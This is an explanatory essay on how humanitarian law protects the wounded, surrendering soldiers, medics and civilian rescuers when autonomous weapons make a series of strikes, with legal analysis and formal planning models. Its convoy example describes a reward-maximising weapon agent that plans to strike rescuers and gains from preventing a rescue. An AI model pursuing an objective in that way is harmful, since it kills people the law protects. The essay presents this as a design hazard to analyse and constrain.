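# Protecting the wounded, the surrendering and their rescuers when autonomous weapons make a series of decisions

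## Why protective rules are hard to keep when a machine plans several steps ahead

International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Its main sources are the Geneva Conventions of 1949, their Additional Protocols and customary rules. IHL does not forbid killing enemy soldiers as such, but it forbids attacking anyone who is hors de combat ("out of the fight"). This covers people in enemy hands, people who are clearly surrendering, and people left defenceless by wounds, sickness, unconsciousness or shipwreck, as long as they neither act hostilely nor try to escape. IHL also forbids attacks on medical personnel and on civilians who take no direct part in hostilities, including civilians who come to help the wounded. A protected person is anyone the law forbids attacking at a given moment. A soldier can change from a lawful target to a protected person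 within moments, and the weapon that has just hit him may cause that change.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. Governments and scholars have argued over the definition for more than a decade, but Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, find enough agreement to speak of a "standard view". Their model case is the US Department of Defense's definition, a weapon that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". In 2026, a United Nations expert group agreed on a similar definition for lethal systems, with the added condition that the engagement results in loss of life.

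The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL, uses much the same definition. Its March 2026 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, explains how these weapons work. A person activates the weapon, and its sensors then measure heat, shape, speed, sound or some other signal. The weapon applies force when the readings match a "target profile", a generalised description of a kind of target, such as a type of military vehicle. The person who activated it therefore does not know exactly what it will strike, or where and when.

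This broad class includes landmines, anti-radiation missiles (which home in on radar signals) and systems that shoot down incoming missiles. A weapon doesn't need artificial intelligence to belong to it. A drone that only locks on to a target its operator has already picked is excluded, however advanced its software. People often classify weapons by the human's role. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) defines a weapon with a human "in the loop" as one that does nothing until a person acts, a weapon with a human "on the loop" as one that runs partly by itself while a person can step in, and an "out of the loop" weapon as one that selects and engages targets on its own. These categories can be hard to separate in practice, since a person can still switch off a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in its sector.

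### How armed forces use these weapons now

Most autonomous weapons attack objects. The ICRC lists missiles and other projectiles, military radars and warships as the typical targets. Armed forces mostly use the weapons where no civilians are present, or put up barriers to keep civilians out. Many of the systems stay in one place. A human operator supervises almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can cancel a strike. Mines are the major exception, and the harm they caused led states to write special treaties about them. *Warfare* points out, however, that a person supervising a fast defensive system such as the US Navy's Phalanx gun may have the power to intervene but be far too slow to use it.

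The ICRC first published its account in October 2025. Two reports that came out in the summer of 2026 fit it badly.

On 6 July 2026, an attack on a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia killed a 19-year-old student and two men. *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation by the Russian news site Meduza, gives the evidence. Ukrainian experts who took apart drone wreckage found cameras but no antennas for a link to an operator. They also found small Nvidia computers holding terrain images for navigation and code that they said showed which kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise. They concluded that an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a gas station, and that the drone then picks its final target there, such as propane tanks. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these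 were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. The missing antennas and recovered code strongly support the Ukrainian experts' conclusion, but it comes from one side in the war, and the New York Times article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

The other report is about an older event and has less evidence behind it. In June 2026 a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry told New Scientist about a test two years earlier in which fully autonomous drones were set to destroy anything in a given area (Oxford Internet Institute, *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*, 2026). *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that the test used ten drones in a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two combatants. It also quotes the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy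 as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the story as unconfirmed. If it is true, the drones' target profile made no exception for soldiers who were already wounded.

The ICRC's description still seems right for most current use. According to Meduza, machine vision until recently worked at scale only in the last stage of an attack, after an operator had chosen the target. Russia and Ukraine are now both testing systems that choose targets themselves. Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gave a similar account in late November, as UN talks on autonomous weapons closed without a commitment to binding rules. They said that drones that strike independently have appeared in select instances but have not been widely rolled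 out.

None of these accounts describes a weapon that plans a series of strikes. The drones flew to an area and exploded there, and no one has reported that one drone's choice depended on what an earlier strike had done. But the ICRC names several trends that lead towards such weapons, including AI in targeting, swarms, and a widening range of targets and situations. Moving from one strike to many changes the problem of protection more than it may seem to.

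### Agents, rewards and trajectories

A landmine has no goal. It explodes when something triggers it, regardless of what will happen afterwards. AI researchers use the word "agent" for a system that chooses actions over time to achieve an objective, which is whatever the people in charge want done. Designers usually express the objective as a reward, a number assigned to each step that is high when the step has brought the objective closer. The reward is a stand-in for what people want, and anything the designers leave out of it affects the agent's choices only if it affects the reward.

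The standard model of this kind of choice is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (how things stand at a given moment), a set of actions, the probabilities that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state, and the rewards. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action, so any history that matters has to be part of the state. If a soldier surrendered ten minutes ago and is now hidden behind a truck, a model whose states record only what the camera shows now has no record of his surrender.

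A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action from what it has observed. A trajectory is one complete run of states and actions, here from activation to the end of the mission. The agent's task is to find the policy π with the highest expected total reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here *s* is the state at step *t*, *a* is the action the policy picks there, *r* is the reward and *T* is the last step. 𝔼 is the average over all the trajectories the policy could produce, weighted by their probability. Because the sum covers the whole trajectory, an action that brings no reward by itself can still be the best one available if it leads to states where the agent can get a lot of reward. In this model, "planning ahead" means only choosing actions in this way, which requires neither malice nor an understanding of war.

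A weapon's most important actions are its engagement decisions: to strike, hold fire, wait, look again or call off a strike. "Decision" is an engineering term here and does not imply anything about who is responsible. The ICRC insists that the decision to carry out an attack is always a human one, whatever the machine computes afterwards.

### The convoy

Suppose a commander orders an autonomous weapon system to stop a column of military vehicles within two hours. The system can strike more than once. Its first strike disables part of the column and leaves wounded soldiers on the road. One soldier raises his hands. An army medic runs forward to treat the wounded, and a villager comes out to help. More than an hour remains and some of the vehicles can still drive on, so the system has not yet met its objective and has more decisions to make.

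For a single strike, the protective rule comes down to whether the law allows the system to attack the target at that moment. That may be hard to determine, but the relevant facts exist before the system chooses. In the convoy example, the system's own first strike changes the facts. The men on the road were lawful targets when the mission began, and they are protected now because of what that strike did to them. The medic was already protected but was not yet near the line of fire, and the villager was still at home. A list of protected people drawn up at activation would be wrong after the first strike, and it could become wrong again at any time because, as the ICRC notes, a person's status can change within seconds. A generalised target profile is poorly suited to tracking these changes, since the wounded man wears the same uniform as before and lies next to the same truck.

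Castellanos-Jankiewicz makes a related criticism of the law. He argues that it treats each attack as the result of one discrete decision, while swarms spread that decision over many machines and sensors. Lawyers can dispute this reading. The ICRC, for example, holds that the existing rules already apply to every strike a weapon may make after activation. But the criticism does fit much engineering practice, where the natural way to add a rule is to test each action just before it happens.

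A series also differs from a single choice because earlier actions determine which later ones are available, and such a test misses this. In an invented example, the system receives a reward of 10 if the column has stopped by the deadline and 0 if it has not. It can strike at once, in which case the rescuers will end up among the vehicles that still run, or it can wait for a moment when the wounded and anyone who helps them will be well clear of the rest. Neither opening strike hits a protected person.

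| Plan | Harms protected persons? | Chance that the column stops | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike at once, then strike again among the rescuers | Yes | 90% | 9 |
| Strike at once, then hold fire | No | 40% | 4 |
| Wait, then strike clear of the rescuers | No | 70% | 7 |

With no protective rule, the agent chooses the plan worth 9. If the rule is part of the planning from the start, it excludes that plan and the agent waits, for 7. If the agent instead plans without the rule and a check reviews each strike just before it happens, the agent starts on the plan worth 9. The check rightly allows the first strike, which harms no one the law protects, and blocks the second. The system ends up with 4, although an hour earlier it could have lawfully waited for 7. This outcome is also dangerous, because the agent's plan still includes striking the rescuers, and their lives depend on the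 check recognising them correctly every time the agent proposes to fire.

Subtracting a penalty for striking the rescuers does not solve this problem. Any penalty smaller than 2 points still leaves the unlawful plan with a higher score than waiting. A larger penalty works in this example, but a valuable enough convoy would outweigh it, and the prohibition on attacking the wounded applies however valuable the target is.

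The deadline makes things worse because it turns caution into a loss. A second look at the man with his hands up takes time the agent could use to stop the column, and the reward gives no credit for checking. The reward also includes nothing about medics. If the soldiers a medic treats could get the trucks moving again, her success lowers the expected reward, which gives the agent a reason to prevent the rescue even though nobody wrote that reason into the reward.

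Better prediction helps only if protection is built into the planner's goals. A planner that can forecast where a column will be in half an hour can perhaps also forecast that people will come to help the wounded. If protecting them is among its goals, it can use that forecast to avoid situations like the one on the road; otherwise, it treats the rescuers' arrival as one more fact to plan around or exploit.

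Engineers have three main methods for building in such a rule. Constrained reinforcement learning trains an agent through trial and error to maximize its reward while keeping the expected total harm to protected persons below a set limit. A shield uses a model of what may follow to block actions that could lead to a violation. A rule-based override is a separate component that checks proposed actions against written rules and vetoes or replaces any that break them.

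## Who is protected from attack, and when protection starts and ends

Each of these methods needs a definition of the people the agent must not attack, and IHL has several overlapping ones. A soldier shot in the leg may meet two of them, one or none, depending on how badly the wound disables him and what he does next.

Most of the definitions come from the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, the 1977 treaty known as Protocol I, which applies to wars between states. The United States signed it but never ratified it. This makes little difference to the core rule, because the ICRC has identified almost the same rule in customary law, which binds all states, and considers that it applies in civil wars too. Common Article 3, which appears in all four Geneva Conventions, also covers civil wars. Its text, reproduced in the ICRC's *Commentary of 2016 Article 3* (2016),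 requires humane treatment for soldiers who have laid down their arms and for those hors de combat through "sickness, wounds, detention, or any other cause".

### Article 41, element by element

Article 41 of Protocol I forbids making a person "the object of attack" once the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, that the person is hors de combat. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status* (2021), Umbrello and Wood point out that the word "should" makes this protection more objective than some others in the law of war. An attacker who attacks someone whose surrender he should have noticed breaks the rule, but he does not necessarily commit a war crime, because Article 85, which lists the Protocol's grave breaches, covers only attackers who knew the person was hors de combat.

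The law bans aiming an attack at such a person. Buchan's *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law* (2018) notes that an attack on a lawful target may still injure people nearby who have surrendered, provided the harm is not excessive compared with the expected military advantage. States count this harm differently. The treaty's balancing rule mentions only civilians, and US doctrine does not count harm to military medics who work among fighting units, though it still requires precautions to reduce the risk to them.

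A person is hors de combat if he meets any one of three conditions, one of which is being "in the power of an adverse Party". This clearly covers a prisoner in a locked room, but it also covers some people who have not been captured. In their 1987 commentary on the Protocol, the ICRC's lawyers extended this protection to any "defenceless" adversary, even one who still has his weapons. Buchan agrees that a person need not have been physically seized, because he may already be so completely in the enemy's power that he is no longer a military threat. The limits of this condition are disputed, and Umbrello and Wood interpret it much more broadly than most lawyers would.

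A person is also hors de combat if he "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", but the treaty does not explain how he must do so. Buchan derives a test from military manuals and past incidents. The person must do something that clearly shows he will take no further part in hostilities, a reasonable opponent in those circumstances must be able to recognize it, and the person must then submit unconditionally to the opponent's authority. Many manuals accept laying down weapons and raising one's hands as a sign of surrender. According to the 1987 commentary, a soldier taken by surprise can surrender by raising his arms even if he is still carrying weapons. The ICRC classes feigned surrender as perfidy, the prohibited act of inviting an enemy to trust in a legal protection in order to betray that trust.

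Protection starts when a soldier surrenders, even if he has not yet been captured. Michael Cottier explains, in a commentary on the statute of the International Criminal Court quoted by the Case Matrix Network, that a soldier becomes a prisoner of war only when he comes into the enemy's hands. Without Article 41, nothing would protect him in the minutes or hours before that.

The remaining condition covers a person who cannot defend himself because wounds or sickness have left him unconscious or otherwise incapacitated. Sleeping soldiers are not covered, so an army may lawfully attack enemy soldiers asleep in their barracks.

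All of this protection depends on the person committing no hostile act and not trying to escape. The 1987 commentary's examples of hostile acts are resuming the fight when the chance arises, trying to communicate with one's own side, and destroying equipment. Buchan finds that states also treat disobedience as a hostile act. During the Falklands War of 1982, the head of the British army's legal services advised that if some Argentine soldiers had surrendered while others were still shooting, British troops could stay in their positions and order the surrendered men to come forward. Men who refused a reasonable order would become lawful targets again, but an order that sent them into crossfire would not be reasonable.

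This reading is harsh, even with Buchan's limits. A man who can't hear an order over gunfire, or doesn't know the language, is no more dangerous than he was a moment earlier, and Buchan himself bases the whole rule on the absence of a threat. The commentary's examples are all things a person does to help his side or harm the other.

A person can also lose protection and get it back. A prisoner who grabs a guard's rifle is a lawful target, but once the guards have overpowered him, he is in their power again and they may not shoot him. Even when a prisoner of war is escaping, the Third Geneva Convention allows guards to use weapons against him only as an extreme measure and after a warning.

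Article 42 of Protocol I forbids attacks on aircrew while they are parachuting from an aircraft in distress. If they land in enemy territory, the enemy must give them a reasonable chance to surrender before attacking, unless they are clearly engaging in a hostile act. The article does not protect paratroopers. IHL does not require an attacker to offer a chance to surrender in any other case, however hopeless the enemy's position. Human rights law may require it in some other cases. In 1982 the UN Human Rights Committee found against Colombia after Colombian police killed suspected members of an armed group without warning them or giving them a chance to surrender. Buchan describes the law for civil wars as unclear and says a growing number of scholars argue that a state must try to make an arrest wherever it has enough control to do so.

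### The wounded, the sick and the shipwrecked

Unlike a soldier who is surrendering, a wounded soldier doesn't have to signal anything to be protected, but his wound alone is not enough. Article 8(a) of Protocol I defines the "wounded" and "sick" as people, whether soldiers or civilians, who need medical care because of an injury, illness or disability and who refrain from any act of hostility. The definition also includes people with no wound, such as newborn babies and expectant mothers.

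Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention requires the parties to "respect and protect" wounded and sick members of the armed forces in all circumstances. Respecting them means not attacking or harming them, and protecting them means taking active steps on their behalf. The article bans any attempt on their lives and bans wilfully leaving them without medical care. It doesn't define "wounded", but Protocol I added a definition 28 years later.

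Article 12, read with Article 8(a), seems to protect more people than Article 41 does. Suppose a soldier from the convoy has a shattered hand, has crawled behind a wheel and is not shooting. He is wounded under Article 8(a) because he needs care and is refraining from hostilities. But he could still fire a pistol with his other hand, so his wound has not made him incapable of defending himself, as Article 41 requires. He also remains a lawful target under US doctrine, where the test is whether a wounded soldier can still fight. The wording of Article 12, read with Article 8(a), protects him, since neither article mentions incapacity.

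The wording seems to favour the wider reading, though borderline cases are hard to decide. For example, a soldier with a sprained ankle who sits in a trench with his unit needs some care and may not be shooting at that moment. Arguably, he has not refrained from hostility if he stays at his post, but the Protocol does not define an act of hostility. A designer who wants a machine to comply under either reading has to use the wider one.

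Article 8(b) defines the shipwrecked as people in peril at sea or in other waters because of a misfortune to them or to their ship or aircraft. They too must refrain from any act of hostility. They remain shipwrecked during their rescue, until they acquire another status, such as prisoner of war. A combat diver on a mission does not qualify, because the diver is in the water by choice, and neither does a gun crew that keeps firing from a sinking ship.

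### People who come to help

The law has no single category of rescuer, so two people giving the same aid to the same wounded man can have entirely different protection.

| Who is helping | Main rule | When the law protects them | What ends the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time military medics | First Geneva Convention, Article 24 | At all times, on or off duty | Acts harmful to the enemy, outside their humanitarian duties |
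| Soldiers trained as auxiliary orderlies or stretcher-bearers | First Geneva Convention, Article 25 | While they carry out medical duties | Returning to other duties, or acts harmful to the enemy |
| Civilians and aid societies | Protocol I, Articles 17 and 51 | At all times | Taking a direct part in hostilities, for as long as it lasts |
| Civil defence workers | Protocol I, Articles 61 to 67 | At all times if they are civilians | Acts harmful to the enemy outside their proper tasks, after an unheeded warning |
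| Ordinary soldiers helping a comrade | None | Never on this ground | Does not apply |

Article 24 covers people who work exclusively at finding, collecting, transporting or treating the wounded and sick, or at preventing disease. It also covers the administrators of medical units, and military chaplains. Because their role is exclusive, they are protected even if they are not performing it at the moment of an attack. They may carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients, so a pistol on a medic's belt is not evidence that she has lost protection. She can lose it if she joins an assault. The red cross or red crescent on her arm shows her status but does not create it, so she is still protected if mud covers the emblem.

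An auxiliary stretcher-bearer may be a lawful target in the morning, protected at noon when he goes out with a stretcher, and a lawful target again by evening. Protocol I reduces these changes in status by recognising temporary medical personnel and protecting them throughout any period, however short, in which they have only medical duties. States outside the Protocol are bound only by the older rule, under which the soldier must be doing medical work when he meets the enemy to be protected.

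Civilians do not need to be assigned to medical work to be protected when they help the wounded. Under Article 17, the inhabitants of an area and aid societies such as the Red Cross may collect and care for the wounded on their own initiative, including in invaded or occupied areas, and no one may harm or punish them for it. Aid society staff who work alongside military medics, with their government's authorisation and under military law, have the same protection as full-time medics. The villager who runs out to the convoy is already protected as a civilian and does not lose that protection by treating a wounded soldier, because this does not count as taking a direct part in hostilities, even if the soldier will fight again.

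Civilians who take a direct part in the fighting lose their protection for that time, which includes preparing the act and its immediate aftermath. The ICRC considers that a civilian who fights, goes home and fights again regains protection each time he stops. The United States rejects what it calls a "revolving door" and holds that a civilian with a pattern of taking part may be attacked between episodes. Buchan calls the US position controversial, and notes that under it such a person would have to surrender to become safe. Which view is adopted determines whether a machine's record of a person should include his past actions.

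Civil defence covers work to protect civilians from the dangers of war and disasters, including rescue, firefighting, first aid and running shelters. Civil defence workers keep their protection even if they take instructions from military authorities or their work incidentally helps wounded soldiers. Soldiers who do this work are protected only if they are assigned to it permanently and exclusively, wear the civil defence sign (a blue triangle on an orange ground), and stay on their own country's territory. An attacker who believes that civil defence workers have abused their role must warn them before attacking and, where appropriate, give them time to stop, and a similar rule applies to medical units. A weapon that cannot give a warning cannot meet the warning requirement by itself.

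A soldier with no medical assignment who drags a wounded friend off the road gets no special protection under the First Convention or Protocol I. He remains a lawful target throughout the rescue, although his wounded friend is not one. A shot aimed at the rescuer may well hit the wounded man, and whether that could make the attack unlawful depends on whether harm to wounded soldiers must be weighed against military advantage. The rescuer's lack of protection is uncomfortable, but it follows from the rule that combatants may be attacked because of their status. They stop being lawful targets only if they surrender, are disabled, or take up an exclusively medical or other protected role.

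### Cases that test the definitions

A wounded man who keeps firing meets neither definition, because he is still committing hostile acts and can evidently defend himself. It is harder to determine when his status changes. If he faints, he becomes hors de combat at once. If he stops shooting and needs care, Article 8(a) covers him as soon as he is refraining from hostility. But a pause to reload looks the same for several seconds, and no treaty specifies how long a pause must last.

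**Retreat.** Troops who run away have not surrendered. In 1991 critics objected when American forces kept attacking Iraqi troops who were clearly retreating near the Kuwait-Iraq border. In its report to Congress, the US Department of Defense replied that retreating troops can still be dangerous, citing the 1950 retreat from the Chosin Reservoir in Korea, in which a heavily outnumbered force of US Marines and attached troops defeated two Chinese armies as it withdrew. The ICRC also accepts that the law permits attacks on retreating forces. The position is less clear for a disabled man who crawls away from a burning truck. Article 41 withdraws protection from anyone who tries to escape, but its purpose suggests that this means escaping the enemy's control to return to the fight, not getting away from a fire.

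**The white flag.** The military manuals of France, Belgium, Cameroon and the Dominican Republic define a white flag as a sign of surrender, which is also what many people think it means. The United States holds that it signals a wish to negotiate and has no other legal meaning. Canada and Côte d'Ivoire warn their troops that it doesn't necessarily mean surrender. The British manual states that the flag's only legal meaning is a wish to communicate, but that in practice it has come to mean surrender when individual soldiers or small groups display it in a fight.

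Buchan recounts an incident at Goose Green in the Falklands, where some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag. A British lieutenant and two men went forward to accept what they took for a surrender, and enemy fire killed all three. The incident is disputed, but it appears that one group of Argentines wanted to surrender and another did not. A white flag therefore can't be a complete test of who is surrendering. It may not cover everyone near it, but it can't be ignored either, because a soldier from a country that treats it as surrender may be relying on it to save his life.

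**Surrender to an aircraft.** During the Iraq War, the crew of a US Apache helicopter attacked a truck carrying two insurgents. The men got out, and the crew radioed that the men wanted to surrender. A military lawyer advised that they "cannot surrender to aircraft" and were still valid targets. The crew killed both. Logs of the incident became public in 2010. Adam Roberts, a scholar of the laws of war, called the advice "dogmatic and wrong". In his view, people on the ground can surrender to aircraft but must do so clearly and unequivocally.

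The advice had some basis in how the United States understands surrender. The Department of Defense acknowledged in its report on the 1991 war, reproduced in the ICRC's *The Concept of "Surrender" in the Conduct of Combat Operations*, that the law does not define precisely when surrender takes effect. It described surrender as an offer by one side and an ability to accept on the other. The US Law of War Manual accordingly requires that accepting the surrender be feasible, meaning that the opposing force can take custody practically and safely. In the manual's example, an anti-aircraft crew fires at one plane and raises its hands seconds before a second plane attacks. The second plane can't land to take the crew prisoner, so they are not hors de combat. The manual does not let a force refuse a surrender merely because guarding prisoners would be inconvenient.

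Buchan would probably reach the same result for the anti-aircraft crew, but on the ground that a pilot with a few seconds to act could not reasonably have discerned the surrender. The two tests give different results in the Apache case, where the helicopter crew had seen the men try to surrender and had time to ask a lawyer. A crew that cannot land may kill the men if surrender depends on custody, but not if it depends on what the attacker could discern.

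The text of Article 41 fits the second answer better. It protects a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, whether or not they are in custody. As Buchan points out, the rule forbids attacking people who have surrendered but does not oblige anyone to detain them. The article even requires a force that has captured prisoners in unusual conditions and cannot evacuate them to release them and take all feasible precautions for their safety. The practical objection is that men who raise their hands to a passing helicopter may pick up their rifles when it has gone. That is a real problem, but under the law they lose their protection as soon as they return to the fight.

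Ukraine has used drones to accept the surrender of Russian soldiers. *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones*, from the Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war at the US Military Academy at West Point, discusses this practice and describes surrender to aircraft as long debated. It too starts from the requirement that accepting a surrender be feasible. But if a drone can accept a surrender, an aircraft's inability to land is weak evidence that acceptance is infeasible.

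A feasibility test would also let an army reduce its enemies' protection by fielding weapons that cannot react to a surrender. Article 40 forbids conducting hostilities on the basis that there will be no survivors, and sending such weapons against infantry comes close to that. Nobody considers artillery shells unlawful for being unable to accept a surrender, but a shell is in the air for a minute or two at most. A weapon that circles over the same men for an hour with its cameras running has time to respond to what they do.

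### Soldiers who face a far superior machine

Umbrello and Wood argue that many healthy, armed soldiers who have not surrendered will count as hors de combat when they face an autonomous weapon. They build the argument on the words "in the power of an adverse Party":

1. Article 41 protects anyone who meets one of its conditions, so a person in the enemy's power needs no wound and no surrender.
2. Being in the enemy's power does not require capture. The 1987 commentary protects defenceless people who still have their weapons, and the purpose of the article is to spare those who are no longer part of the combat.
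3. A soldier is part of the combat only if he has some power to harm his enemy.
4. Whether he has that power depends on what both sides can do, so his legal status depends on it too.
5. Autonomous weapons will increasingly meet soldiers who can harm neither the weapon nor anyone it supports.

If all this is right, such a weapon must leave those soldiers alone unless they commit a hostile act or try to escape.

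Most of the argument rests on the claim about power to harm, which Umbrello and Wood support with an invented encounter set in the 1991 Gulf War. A column of tanks, far from any friendly troops or civilians, meets a platoon of Iraqi infantry. The Iraqis have rifles, which can't hurt a tank, and no radio to call for help. The tank crews can drive on, disarm them, capture them or kill them at no risk. Umbrello and Wood hold that the Iraqis are out of the fight. They then add foot soldiers to the column. The Iraqis are now even more outmatched, but they are back in the fight because they can shoot the foot soldiers. Umbrello and Wood therefore suggest that the commentary should have described a protected adversary as "powerless" instead of "defenceless".

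Umbrello and Wood apply the same reasoning to a fully autonomous Reaper drone on its way to strike an insurgent leader. The drone passes over a heavily armed company in the hills that cannot harm it, so the company is arguably hors de combat. If the drone were instead covering a team of Navy SEALs on the ground, the same company would be a lawful target. Umbrello and Wood conclude that no single standard will suit all autonomous weapons and that commanders must be able to change the standard during an operation.

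The obvious objection is that armies routinely attack people who cannot hit back, and states regard this as lawful. Umbrello and Wood raise a version of this objection. In their example, everyone agrees that a train carrying tanks and their crews to a distant front may be attacked, although its passengers cannot fight yet. They concede that they have no direct answer. They reply that the law is not fully coherent anyway, since it protects an unconscious soldier but not a sleeping one, and they add a variant in which the train cannot reach the front because every strong bridge has been destroyed. But an inconsistency in the existing rule is weak support for extending it, and the rule on retreat counts against extending it, since retreating soldiers remain lawful targets largely because they may fight later.

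Umbrello and Wood also allow, in a note, that people who can harm others may count as being in combat even if they can't harm the attacker. This undermines their drone example, because the company in the hills could attack a patrol or a village the next day. The company counts as out of the fight only if one considers just the drone's present mission, and it is hard to see why the law should take such a narrow view.

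Another difficulty is that protection would depend on the machine's armour. Infantry can shoot down a cheap, flimsy drone, so they have some power against it and it would be allowed to kill them. A drone armoured well enough to withstand their fire would have to spare the same soldiers. Umbrello and Wood accept this kind of variation as part of their view. Yet losing a cheap drone puts no one's life at risk, and the soldiers pose the same danger to people whichever drone they face.

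They do not take the argument to its limit. They write that the Iraqis in the tank example do not necessarily count as hors de combat, and that reasonable people will disagree about when someone is in the enemy's power. The broad version does not describe the law that states now follow. A narrower version is plausible and close to what Buchan accepts. On this version, some people are so completely at the enemy's mercy that they threaten no one, and Article 41 protects them even if they have not signalled surrender. Some legal scholars defended this view before the debate about autonomous weapons, while others hold that only wounds, sickness or surrender can make a soldier hors de combat. A weapon that strikes more than once could easily create such a case if its first strike destroys the soldiers' weapons and leaves the soldiers unhurt in the open beneath it.

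## What the law demands over a series of strikes

Article 41 governs whether a weapon may be aimed at a particular soldier at a given moment. When a weapon strikes more than once, IHL also governs what its users must do before each strike, what they owe the people it leaves wounded, and how much harm to bystanders they may accept. Some of these rules permit trade-offs and others do not, so the two kinds need different mathematics when written as constraints.

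### Prohibitions, weighing, ordered steps and duties to act

The ban on attacking people hors de combat is absolute, even when the mission is important. The ban on denying quarter in Article 40 is also absolute, but it concerns how a force conducts its operations as a whole. The ICRC warns that weapons which select human targets but cannot recognise surrender or incapacity may violate Article 40. The risk is greatest in swarms or other large-scale use, where users can expect many strikes on soldiers who are already out of the fight.

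The proportionality rule in Articles 51 and 57 of Protocol I forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule covers incidental harm, meaning harm to people and things the attacker is not aiming at. The treaty gives no formula for weighing lives against military advantage. In the ICRC's view, the attacker must count all reasonably foreseeable harm, direct or indirect, with no fixed limit in time or distance. If a system is going to strike the same road twice, its users can foresee that villagers will come to help between the strikes, so the expected harm to those villagers counts.

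Article 57 also prescribes steps. Planners must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective without special protection, and must choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low. They must give effective advance warning of an attack that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or that the harm would be excessive. Order also matters when a medical unit has abused its status. The unit must be warned, and an otherwise lawful strike on it is unlawful until it has ignored the warning.

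"Feasible" means practically possible given the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. The ICRC argues that choosing an autonomous weapon cannot lower this standard. If a slower, human-operated weapon would have allowed a warning or a final check of the target, the attacker cannot use the autonomous weapon's speed as an excuse for omitting it, and may have to use the slower weapon.

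Finally, the law imposes duties to act. Article 15 of the First Geneva Convention requires the parties to take all possible measures, without delay, to search for and collect the wounded and sick, protect them from ill-treatment and ensure their care. This duty applies "at all times, and particularly after an engagement". Article 18 of the Second Geneva Convention sets a similar duty at sea, and Common Article 3 has a shorter version for civil wars.

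These duties fall on the parties to the conflict, and what is possible for a party depends partly on what it knows. A drone cannot carry the wounded, but if it has filmed where men fell, its side has information that an artillery battery would lack. The drone's users could pass the location to medics, or hold fire while the enemy collects its wounded. Article 15 calls for local pauses in the fighting whenever circumstances permit.

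### Whether wounded soldiers and medics count in the weighing

Suppose one truck in the convoy can still drive, and two wounded soldiers, the army medic and the villager are beside it. A second strike aimed at the truck would probably kill all four. The expected harm to the villager counts because he is a civilian. Lawyers disagree about whether the expected harm to the other three counts.

The case for leaving the wounded, the surrendering and military medics out of the proportionality assessment starts from the text of the rule, which mentions only civilians and civilian objects. The US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual says attackers generally need not count military personnel who are hors de combat, and it treats medics who work close to the fighting as having accepted the risk. Another worry is practical, since most battlefields have wounded soldiers on them and an attacker can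 rarely count the enemy's.

The ICRC takes the opposite view. It argues in its commentary on the Second Geneva Convention that if civilians count, "all the more so should the wounded, sick and shipwrecked" (quoted in *Expert Q&A on U.S. Military Actions in Venezuela and Boat Strikes*, 2025, from Just Security, an online journal of national security law). The San Remo Manual, an expert restatement of the law of naval warfare, defines collateral casualties as civilians "or other protected persons". Even US practice is not uniform, as Just Security cites a 2012 Joint Chiefs of Staff targeting document that applies proportionality to noncombatants, defined to include the wounded, sick and shipwrecked.

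The argument from accepted risk works best for a medic who chooses to work inside a fighting unit. It is much weaker for an unconscious man, who cannot move away from the truck. The textual argument is stronger, but it has an awkward result. If the villager goes home, then under the US reading nobody is left to count in the proportionality assessment, and no amount of expected harm to the other three could make the strike disproportionate.

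They would still benefit from the precautions the US manual requires. If the system could wait ten minutes for the truck to drive clear, it would have to wait. Precautions cannot help when there is no other way to hit the truck, and the two readings then give different answers. A designer who wants to comply with both has to count all four people.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists use a distinction that helps to sort these rules. In 1977 Leslie Lamport separated safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider later made the distinction exact. Let *P* be the set of trajectories that satisfy some rule:

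- *P* is a safety property if every trajectory outside *P* has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into *P*.
- *P* is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation in *P*.

A breach of a safety property therefore happens at a definite step, and no later step can undo it. While the run continues, no one can observe that a liveness property has failed, because the good event may still happen. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of trajectories combines a safety property and a liveness property.

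"Never strike a person who is hors de combat" is a safety property. So is "never strike a medical unit before a warning has gone unheeded", although the system's state must then record whether anyone has given the warning. The duty to call off an attack is also a safety property, because continuing the attack after the target's protection has become apparent is a definite bad event.

"The wounded are eventually collected" is a liveness property, which requires something to happen. A weapon that does nothing breaks no prohibition, but it also contributes nothing to a search for the wounded. A liveness property alone is too weak for Article 15, because a party that always plans to search later never visibly breaks it, even as the wounded bleed to death. The words "without delay" call for a deadline, such as "the search begins within *d* steps of the strike". The deadline makes the rule a safety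 property, since missing it is a definite bad event. The law doesn't set *d*, so someone has to choose a value for the circumstances. The duty is to take all possible measures, so a party that searches properly and finds nobody has complied.

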